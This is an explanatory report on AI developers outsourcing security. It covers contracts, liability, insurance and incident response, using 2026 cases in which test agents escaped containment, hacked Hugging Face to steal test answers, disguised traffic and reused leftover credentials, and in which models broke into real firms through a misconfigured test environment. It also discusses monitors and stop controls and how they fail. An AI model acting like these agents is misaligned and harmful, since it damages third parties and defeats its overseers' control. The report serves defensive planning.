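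Audit rights let the developer check all of this instead of relying on the vendor's assurances. The two sides can start from a published list of controls. Mayer Brown mentions one from NIST and another from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. It expects the two sides to negotiate over how much the vendor must reveal about its design, since a full description could help attackers or competitors. If the vendor won't show its systems to every client, an outside auditor could inspect them and report to all the clients. The developer should still keep the right to run unannounced tests, because an inspection shows what controls the vendor has but not whether anyone reads the alerts overnight.

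An audit that finds problems is of little use if the developer can't switch vendors. After a few years, the vendor may hold all the detection rules and records of past incidents, and employ the only people who understand them. The contract should let the developer take the rules and records in a form another firm can use, and require the vendor to keep working for perhaps three months while its replacement starts. At the end, the vendor must delete its copies, and the developer must cancel all of the vendor's keys and accounts.

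The developer should also be free to end the contract if someone buys the vendor. For example, OpenAI has agreed to acquire Promptfoo, and a rival developer that used Promptfoo's tools on unreleased models would want to stop before OpenAI could see the results.

### Liability caps and Delta's case

Most security vendors limit how much they will pay if something goes wrong, and a customer's loss can far exceed that limit. Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

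Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let part of the case continue, though reports differ on how much. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue much of the lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability. Delta can still try to prove computer trespass and gross negligence, which means extreme carelessness. This is a modest victory for Delta, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail.

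FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's view that the judge's ruling acknowledged the cap and emphasised a rule that makes it hard for a business to recover purely financial losses outside its contract. Even if the judge acknowledged the cap, that does not mean she enforced it. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report it filed in March 2026, says that the two sides were still gathering evidence and that the company could not estimate its possible loss. The court had not yet decided whether gross negligence would let a client recover more than the cap.

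Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, told Security Management that Delta would have a very hard time proving negligence. He added that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a client can win in court and still recover very little.

Vendors have a good reason to insist on liability caps. In the earlier cost example, a vendor that accepted full liability for the 0.3 points of risk it adds would have to raise its $1.2 million fee by about $0.9 million, which would eliminate the developer's saving. A small firm couldn't pay $300 million, so its promise of unlimited liability would be worth no more than its assets and insurance.

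A developer can still negotiate a higher liability cap for harm the vendor is best placed to prevent, such as misuse of the vendor's own accounts. In the example, raising that cap to $30 million would add about $90,000 a year to the vendor's expected costs. That is affordable, and the higher cap gives the vendor far more reason to guard its access than a $3,300 refund does.

The developer should also check which losses the contract covers. Many contracts exclude indirect losses, which often include lost future sales. If a developer's weights are stolen, lost future sales may be most of the loss, so it could recover almost nothing even under a high cap. It would do better to list the losses the vendor must cover, including the costs of investigating the incident, replacing keys and equipment, and informing customers.

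People outside the contract may recover nothing. Passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled in the outage sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026. A contract between a developer and its vendor would likewise not help a hospital that someone attacked with stolen weights.

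Failures still cost vendors money when their liability is capped. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters over two financial years, after subtracting expected insurance payments. It also disclosed that insurance would cover all the settlement offers it had made to certain customers, which were small in total. Insurance helps ensure that a vendor can pay, but it also gives the vendor less reason to be careful.

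### What insurers add

The developer can ask the vendor to hold a minimum amount of insurance, and can also buy its own policy. Without that minimum, a vendor might agree to a $30 million liability cap but go bankrupt over a $5 million claim.

Insurers have also begun working directly with security vendors. Liberty Mutual, Coalition, Resilience and the brokers Marsh and Lockton have joined QuiltWorks, according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike Partners with Cyber Insurers to Tackle Frontier AI Risk*. They plan to help clients estimate how much an AI-enabled attack could cost and decide which weaknesses to fix first. In return, insurers get a continuous view of clients' weaknesses, which should help them decide whom to insure and at what price.

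This could improve security, since an insurer that pays for breaches wants its customers to fix serious flaws. But the announcement gives no policy terms or limits, so a client can't tell what the insurance would cover. A client should also find out what the vendor tells the insurer, because a record of an unfixed flaw might raise the client's premium or give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim. The client may also feel pressure to keep CrowdStrike's product if dropping it makes insurance more expensive.

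Some vendors offer an insured warranty. CrowdStrike gives customers of Falcon Complete, its managed service, a limited warranty that covers certain costs after a breach. By January 2026, the company had not incurred any material costs from its warranties and indemnities. This may be because its customers had few serious breaches, or because the warranty's conditions are hard to meet.

Policies can also lead to long disputes. United Airlines wants its cyber insurer to pay for losses from the 2024 outage, but the insurer argues that others have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Southwest Airlines fought Liberty for years over an earlier disruption that affected about 475,000 customers. Liberty's $10 million of cover applied only to losses above $50 million, and Liberty denied that Southwest's losses had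 reached that level, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*. A federal court sided with Southwest in January 2026.

An AI developer and its insurer may disagree over the value of stolen model weights, so the developer could ask the insurer to agree on a fixed payment in advance. The developer also needs to know whether the policy covers damage an AI agent does without any attacker, since a policy written for hacking may not.

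### What the developer can't hand over

A contract can make the vendor repay a fine or do the work that a law requires, but it doesn't usually transfer the legal duty. Article 55 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer can hire a security firm to help with both, but remains responsible under the Act. If the vendor takes two days to report a break-in to the developer, the developer has to explain the delay to the regulator. The vendor's deadline for giving notice should therefore be much shorter than the developer's.

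The developer's customers keep duties too. Mayer Brown says the EU AI Act sets risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity requirements for companies that use agents in high-risk areas such as human resources. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In October 2025, New York's financial regulator issued guidance calling on the firms it supervises to address AI in vendor contracts, specify audit rights and keep assessing the risks. A bank that outsources its agent monitoring therefore still has to understand and check that monitoring.

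Other official advice is voluntary. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, recommended that organisations start by giving agents low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that such guidance can point to risks that later lead to lawsuits. A developer that ignored the guidance might struggle to argue that it had been careful.

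Delta's experience also shows that much of the blame can fall on the client. CrowdStrike and Microsoft attributed its slow recovery to outdated computer systems and its refusal of their help. The American government investigated the meltdown and later closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Delta also had to deal with passengers stuck at the airport, whatever the courts decide about CrowdStrike's update.

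Some decisions should stay with the developer even when no law requires it. A vendor can estimate the chance that an attacker will steal a model, but it shouldn't decide how much of that risk is acceptable, because the developer and the public would bear most of the harm. The vendor also shouldn't decide whether to release a model with known weaknesses. Either decision may also affect the vendor's fees.

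The developer still has routine duties, such as knowing which systems and agents it runs, keeping the vendor's equipment connected and closing the accounts of people who leave. Under several of the contracts that Hui and colleagues surveyed, the vendor paid compensation only if the client's contact details were accurate. A developer that forgets to update a phone number could miss the vendor's warning and lose the compensation.

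## Stopping an attack with a vendor on call

A contract can give a vendor permission to stop an attack, but somebody still has to notice the attack and act before it spreads. Both companies involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face have published detailed accounts of how they did this. The intruders were OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who believe the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was during the attack, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

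### What the defenders noticed and when

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the defenders noticed or did | Part played by outside firms |
|---|---|---|
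| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, whose on-call staff let the test continue | Not stated |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI took the affected system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials | Not stated |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut off its access | Not stated |
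| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement | Forensic specialists were helping to investigate |
| 19–20 July | After a third alert, OpenAI recognised its agents, began to contain them and told Hugging Face | CrowdStrike advised OpenAI from the early days of its response |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | CrowdStrike continued to advise |

In June, OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The mistake was understandable because hacking tests normally produce activity that looks like an attack. An outside analyst would have known even less about what was normal, but a vendor with a standing instruction to pause any test whose agents probed other systems could have acted without that knowledge. Pausing one test would have disrupted OpenAI's work only slightly.

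OpenAI responded more firmly to the July alert. It found signs that agents had taken control of a shared system, so it rebuilt the system and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. An outside response firm could have asked OpenAI to explain those messages before the restart, but only if OpenAI had shown it the records.

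The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents' first command on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator control across several clusters (groups of machines). The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday.

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security vendor Anzenna, says the software connected the signals but didn't mark the result as urgent, so it never woke the on-call staff. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT firm noze, instead blames a failure to connect the signals. Hugging Face's first account supports Anzenna on that point, saying that connecting the signals exposed the attack. The company has since changed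 its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A vendor's night shift might have helped, because its analysts would already have been awake. They would still have needed to receive the signals and judge them urgent, which Hugging Face's own software failed to do. Anzenna notes that Hugging Face hasn't said when the alert fired, so outsiders can't calculate how much time a vendor would have saved. It could have saved at most about 46 hours, the time between the first command and the last recorded action.

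OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's own agents had collected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and so realised who the attacker was. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

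If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier, although it is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then. A response firm working for both could have noticed the match if each had let it compare their files. The delay didn't prolong the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems.

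OpenAI (2026) says CrowdStrike helped the company check its understanding of what the models had done, and the technical report adds that OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Neither document says whether CrowdStrike isolated machines or was watching OpenAI's systems beforehand, so its known role doesn't include stopping the attack. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood review to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the review leaves out both the June decision and the containment on 20 July.

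### How much an agent can do in fifteen minutes

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which began on 9 July and spanned almost 108 hours. On average, the agents took one action every 22 seconds. If a vendor's analyst spots such an attack and waits fifteen minutes for approval to act, the agents take about 40 more actions at that rate.

The counts varied widely from day to day, which the average doesn't show. The table uses noze's daily counts and, for the first and last days, includes only the recorded hours.

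| Day | Recorded actions | Average gap | Actions in 15 minutes | Actions in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21 seconds | 44 | 88 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds | 12 | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds | 80 | 160 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds | 41 | 81 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 45 seconds | 20 | 40 |

On the busiest day, the agents would have taken twice as many actions during a fifteen-minute wait as the overall average suggests. Many agents were working at once, so they may have acted much faster still in the busiest minutes. But Hugging Face couldn't have seen all of the actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the agents' entry into its production systems to 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions took place elsewhere.

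The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Hundreds of them may only have listed files, while on the evening of 11 July a single stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters. A vendor can't know which of the next 40 actions will be that harmful, so it needs permission to do some things without asking.

Whether a vendor should act immediately depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm the attacker would do while the vendor waits, and C the harm the vendor's action would do if the alert is false. If the action would prevent the attacker's harm, the vendor should act when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C.

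Suppose only one alert in 100 is real, but a real attacker would do $100,000 of harm while the vendor waits. Acting immediately prevents an average of $1,000 of harm per alert. If isolating a laptop costs $100 in lost work, false alarms cost an average of $99 per alert, so the vendor should isolate it immediately. If stopping a training job wastes $50,000, false alarms cost an average of $49,500 per alert, so the vendor should first gather more evidence. Stopping the job becomes worthwhile when the alert has more than a one in three chance of being real.

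A developer can turn this into a list of permissions before an attack:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Vendor's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a key or lock an account | Someone has to log in again | Act immediately |
| Isolate a staff computer | One person loses some work | Act immediately |
| Pause a test whose agent has left its permitted area | Researchers lose a few hours | Act immediately |
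| Disconnect a training cluster | An expensive job may fail | Ask, except after agreed signs of theft |
| Shut down the public service | Every customer loses access | Ask a named executive |
| Erase or rebuild a machine | Evidence disappears | Ask, and copy the evidence first |

A limit on how many actions a vendor can take per hour could slow the response to a large attack, so the developer needs someone on duty who can raise the limit within minutes. The earlier example let a vendor lock only 20 accounts an hour. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. At 20 an hour, disabling the repositories alone would have taken more than 15 hours.

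### Choosing the investigators' AI model in advance

Investigators have to work out what an intruder touched before they can be sure an attack is over. Hugging Face first tried to do this with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

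Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own computers. The company says analyzing more than 17,000 events with AI took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding that traffic. A company that relied on the simple search could have left most of the stolen keys working.

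OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but a company can't count on getting approval during an attack. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, writes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Before signing a contract, a developer should ask which models the vendor will use in an investigation and have the vendor test them on the full records of an old attack. The vendor should also have a second model ready on computers that it or the developer controls, so that the investigation can continue if the first model's owner refuses a request, changes its safeguards or has an outage.

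GLM-5.2 is Chinese, but an open-weight model from another country would serve the same purpose if it passed the same test. Some clients, such as military contractors, may not be allowed to use a Chinese model. Running the model on isolated computers keeps the stolen credentials in the logs from leaking, but the model's analysis could still be wrong. Investigators should check important findings by hand or with a model from a different developer. This matters even more when a developer uses one of its own models to investigate another, because the two may have the same blind spots.

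The evidence can also mislead people. SANS says Hugging Face's responders had to sort through agents' long monologues and test code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder). Experience with human attackers may not help a vendor much with such records, but practice on an agent's records should make it quicker.

### Finding an attack and stopping it

Detecting an attack can take much longer than containing it. An incident during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 went unnoticed for three days, then took about an hour to contain. A vendor would have saved 36 hours by halving the detection time, but only about 30 minutes by halving the containment time. Anthropic took months to notice the break-ins by its own models.

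OpenAI contained the agents on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert. The slowest step was deciding what its alerts meant, and faster detection software alone would not have fixed that.

OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the models often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI said this after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An outside vendor would normally see only network and computer records. To match this monitoring, the vendor would need access to the models' reasoning, which many developers would want to keep private.

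OpenAI also aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If those on call can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Agents working at the average speed of 11 July would take about 320 actions in that hour. An hour is a big improvement on 23 days, but it is too slow to be the only defence, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

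Its planned stop tools would let OpenAI's own responders halt all tests of a given type, or all tests that use a given kind of agent. A developer comparing other stop controls, such as OpenAI's Control Room, CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch and Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, should ask what each one stops and who can use it. As with the vendor's other powers, letting the vendor use a stop control would allow a faster response at night but increase the harm an intruder at the vendor could do.

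A switch that stops an agent's program may leave its credentials working. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Whoever stops an agent therefore also has to cancel every credential it could have copied, including ones it may have shared with other agents.

The switch also has to reach every copy of the model. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work that used the model family behind the attack. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version. A vendor can search for running copies, but it needs a complete list of the developer's computing systems to know where to look.

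### The American government's response guide

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling such incidents. The guide is voluntary and extends NIST's existing advice on responding to cyber-attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it uses the Trump administration's official term for AI, "super intelligence".

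National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because it treats those actions as instructed. That distinction is useful for finding the cause, but a vendor watching an agent copy files may not know the cause for days, so the vendor should take the same first steps in both cases.

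The guide advises operators to prepare by giving agents only the access they need and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. Operators should assume that agents will often find mistakes in these controls. They should also run drills, and begin a test or training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the agencies recommend independent outside auditors. A vendor can serve as a tester or auditor, but the firm that runs the defences should not also audit them. The firm that will respond to an attack should join the drills and practise using its emergency accounts. Participants in a NIST workshop also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

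To detect an attack, operators should define what each agent may do and plant canaries, which are decoy files or accounts that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the guide also calls for several monitoring models, ideally from different families, and for monitors and logs that agents cannot alter. An outside vendor could supply a monitor from a different family and watch computers and networks around the clock. The developer is better placed to watch the models' reasoning and judge whether an action was part of the task.

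A co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guide's monitoring layers leave out identity, the accounts and keys agents use to act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this debate, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument, since much of the damage came from stolen credentials. Vendors are also good at monitoring identity.

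The operator should cut off the agent automatically and, if the incident is serious, pause similar agents too. It should then cancel any passwords and keys the agent may have used, and look for hidden ways back in. The guide also calls for shutdown policies for when the monitoring itself fails. Investigators need the model weights, saved versions and tamper-proof logs, so the operator should not rush to delete them. A vendor can take the first reversible steps to cut off the agent, copy the affected machines and trace the stolen keys. It doesn't need to hold the weights, because the developer can preserve them.

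**Recover.** Before restarting any agents, the operator should check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls all work. A second outside firm is most useful at this stage, because it can attack the rebuilt system while the developer's own staff are under pressure to resume. When OpenAI restarted its agents on 7 July, they got out again within about a day. They used a previously unknown flaw, which outside testers might also have missed. But a test with no internet-connected system within reach, or a small, closely watched trial, would have limited the damage. The developer's senior leaders should approve the restart, because they bear the consequences of both a delay and another escape.

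Organisations should meet any legal duty to report to CISA, share incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as they can. The vendor's contract should require it to hand over the timeline and evidence quickly, but the developer has to send the reports and warn anyone its agents have harmed.

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the guide is written for developers and neglects their victims. By the co-founder's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the agents as its own, but took 84 days to notify Australia of another breach. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A victim can't rely on the developer to warn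 it in time, so it needs its own logs and someone, in-house or at a vendor, who will act on them even at the weekend.

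## When the vendor is the source of the breach

In 2026, the evaluation vendor Irregular mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, and as a result models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular was testing how well the models could attack, not defending anyone's systems, but the case is a well-documented example of one vendor's mistake affecting several leading developers.

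### One test environment, four developers

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an imaginary company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic's prompts told Claude it had no internet access. But the machines were online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

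In one exercise, the model's task was to help a malicious employee steal data from his company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check whether an invented company name belongs to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website. In a small number of runs, the model searched for the company online and found the real site, which had such poor security that most leading models could break in.

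| Developer | What its models broke into | Earliest known break-in | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least four organisations | January 2026 | Its own review, from 23 July | 30 July, and 9 September for the January case |
| OpenAI | One website | Not disclosed | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside service | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
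| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Adding up these figures would probably count some victims more than once. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the site with the matching name, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a similar coincidence. Models from all three developers may have broken into the same badly protected business.

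Anthropic has published the most detail. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs, copying credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new programs to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

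In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled the machine it was supposed to attack. It tried to quit eight times but couldn't, and eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as mainly an operational failure. By September, it had decided that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that their targets were real and kept going when they might do harm. It still believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the test environment had been offline, as intended.

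### How the fault went unnoticed

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. That was about three months after the earliest break-ins Anthropic had found and roughly two months after Google's. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

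The first search missed the January break-in. Anthropic discovered it in August, at least six months later, while collecting records for METR to examine, so the outside review helped before METR started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic admits that it had usually checked only a sample of test records. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance. Irregular adds that its logs are full of permitted attacks, which ordinary monitoring tools also flag. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment before each test would have been much less work.

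### What Irregular said and declined to say

An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The spokesperson also denied that it involved a "sophisticated cyber action". That denial is reasonable for guessing a weak password, but it fits poorly with the effort Mythos 5 made to publish its program.

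*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Irregular already knew that it had affected Google, which it had told about Gemini's break-ins in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said that Gemini had done no damage. It decided not to make the break-ins public and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

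Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and there are so few leading developers that admitting to even one more affected client might have identified that client. But because Irregular stayed silent, the public couldn't tell how far the problem had spread, and neither could any client it had not yet told.

Irregular's explanations have also changed. Its August account traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, chief executive Dan Lahav describes one configuration error in an environment used for many tests. His explanation fits Anthropic's evidence better.

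His co-founder, Omer Nevo, put part of the blame on Anthropic, telling Globes that it had given the model instructions Irregular couldn't see and that these contributed to the PyPI attack. Both companies' accounts can be true, since Irregular controlled the machines while Anthropic wrote the prompt that wrongly described them. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were entirely responsible.

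At an event in London, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests. That could explain one missed check, but models got onto the internet in January and again in April and May. Lahav also said the company solved the problem the same day, which must mean the day someone found it.

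### What the companies changed

Before resuming the outside cyber tests it had paused, Anthropic asked testers to commit to new practices. Testers are to block internet access by default, check the block before every test, and let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. Each exercise must have a possible solution, because a model that can't finish legitimately is more likely to attack something else, as happened in January. Prompts should forbid the model from using the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. Software must also monitor each run and end any that goes out of bounds.

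OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on limits for outside tests, when it allows internet access and how quickly testers must report an incident. By 7 August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor. The cutoff may not last, because Lahav and Britain's AI Security Institute both argue that realistic tests can require controlled internet access. Irregular also says it is checking more test records by hand and has set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions.

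Some politicians hold the developers responsible as well. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

The case doesn't seem to have hurt Irregular's business. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that relationships had grown stronger. He has an obvious reason to say so, but Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that investors were considering a high price for the firm. This suggests that the fear of losing clients may not keep a vendor careful, especially where developers have few alternatives.

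### What a buyer of defence can learn from it

The Irregular case isn't evidence that outside defenders are worse than in-house ones. Irregular had no intruders to detect. The victims were third parties, and Irregular reports no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. Other evaluation vendors may also have done better. METR (2026) said in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone.

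The way the fault spread is more relevant, because a managed detection vendor also uses the same software and similar settings for many clients, so one wrong setting could expose them all. The consequences could be worse than in Irregular's case, because a defender has access to the developer's own systems. A developer should therefore check a vendor's important settings itself, even if the vendor has better specialists.

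### Other ways a vendor can fail

Attackers can turn a security tool against its users. In March 2026, attackers published versions of Trivy, Aqua Security's free program for scanning software for known flaws, that stole passwords and keys. Malicious versions of LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many developers, followed within days. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy to check their own software and believed that the attackers had got in through it.

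LiteLLM was a valuable target because computers that run it often hold API keys for several AI developers. The security company that ran Mythos 5's program had a similar weakness, since its scanner had access to credentials for other systems. Developers should run scanners on machines without valuable keys. They can also wait a few days before installing a new version, although this delays urgent fixes.

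A vendor's staff can misuse access that the developer gave them for legitimate work. News reports in April 2026 said that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, partly through the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. When a login is valid, the developer has to detect misuse from what the person does with it. That is easier if everyone at the vendor has a separate key and the developer can see what each key is used for.

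Suppliers that don't provide security can also lose data. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel that included some API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel learned of the attack on 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

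The attacker got no conversations, passwords or API keys. But a list of people who build software with OpenAI's models is useful to anyone who wants to send them convincing fake emails. Replacing names and addresses with codes would have reduced the damage.

A vendor can also do great damage without any attacker. The CrowdStrike update that grounded Delta's flights in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software supplied 20 values to a new set of detection rules, which tried to read a twenty-first. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a few thousand machines first, it would probably have discovered the mistake before most customers did.

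### When developers share a vendor

Suppose four AI developers each hire a different security vendor, and each vendor independently has a 2% chance per year of a failure that exposes its client. The chance that all four developers are exposed in the same year is about 1 in 6 million. If they share one vendor with a 2% chance per year of a failure that exposes all its clients, that chance is 1 in 50.

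| Developers exposed in a year | Four separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 98% |
| One | 7.5% | 0% |
| Two | 0.23% | 0% |
| Three | 0.003% | 0% |
| All four | 0.000016% | 2% |

The expected number of developers exposed is 0.08 a year whether the four developers share a vendor or use separate ones. Sharing a vendor makes a year without any failure more likely, but each failure then exposes all four.

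This matters if four simultaneous failures do more than four times the harm of one. For example, customers of one affected developer can switch to another, but not if all four have to shut down. Suppose losing all four at once adds $2 billion of harm. The expected additional harm is then $40 million a year with a shared vendor and $320 a year with separate vendors.

Separate vendors may be less independent than they look. If all four use the same scanner, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of using it to reach all their clients, the chance that all four developers are breached in the same year is at least 0.5%. That is more than 30,000 times the chance with independent vendors. Before relying on a second vendor as a backup, a developer should ask which tools, cloud services and subcontractors the two vendors share.

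The best argument for sharing a vendor is that in-house teams fail too. OpenAI's models escaped from its test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. If less experienced in-house teams each had a 4% annual chance of failure, twice the vendor's, the expected number of developers exposed would double to 0.16 a year, but all four would still fail in the same year only about once in 390,000 years.

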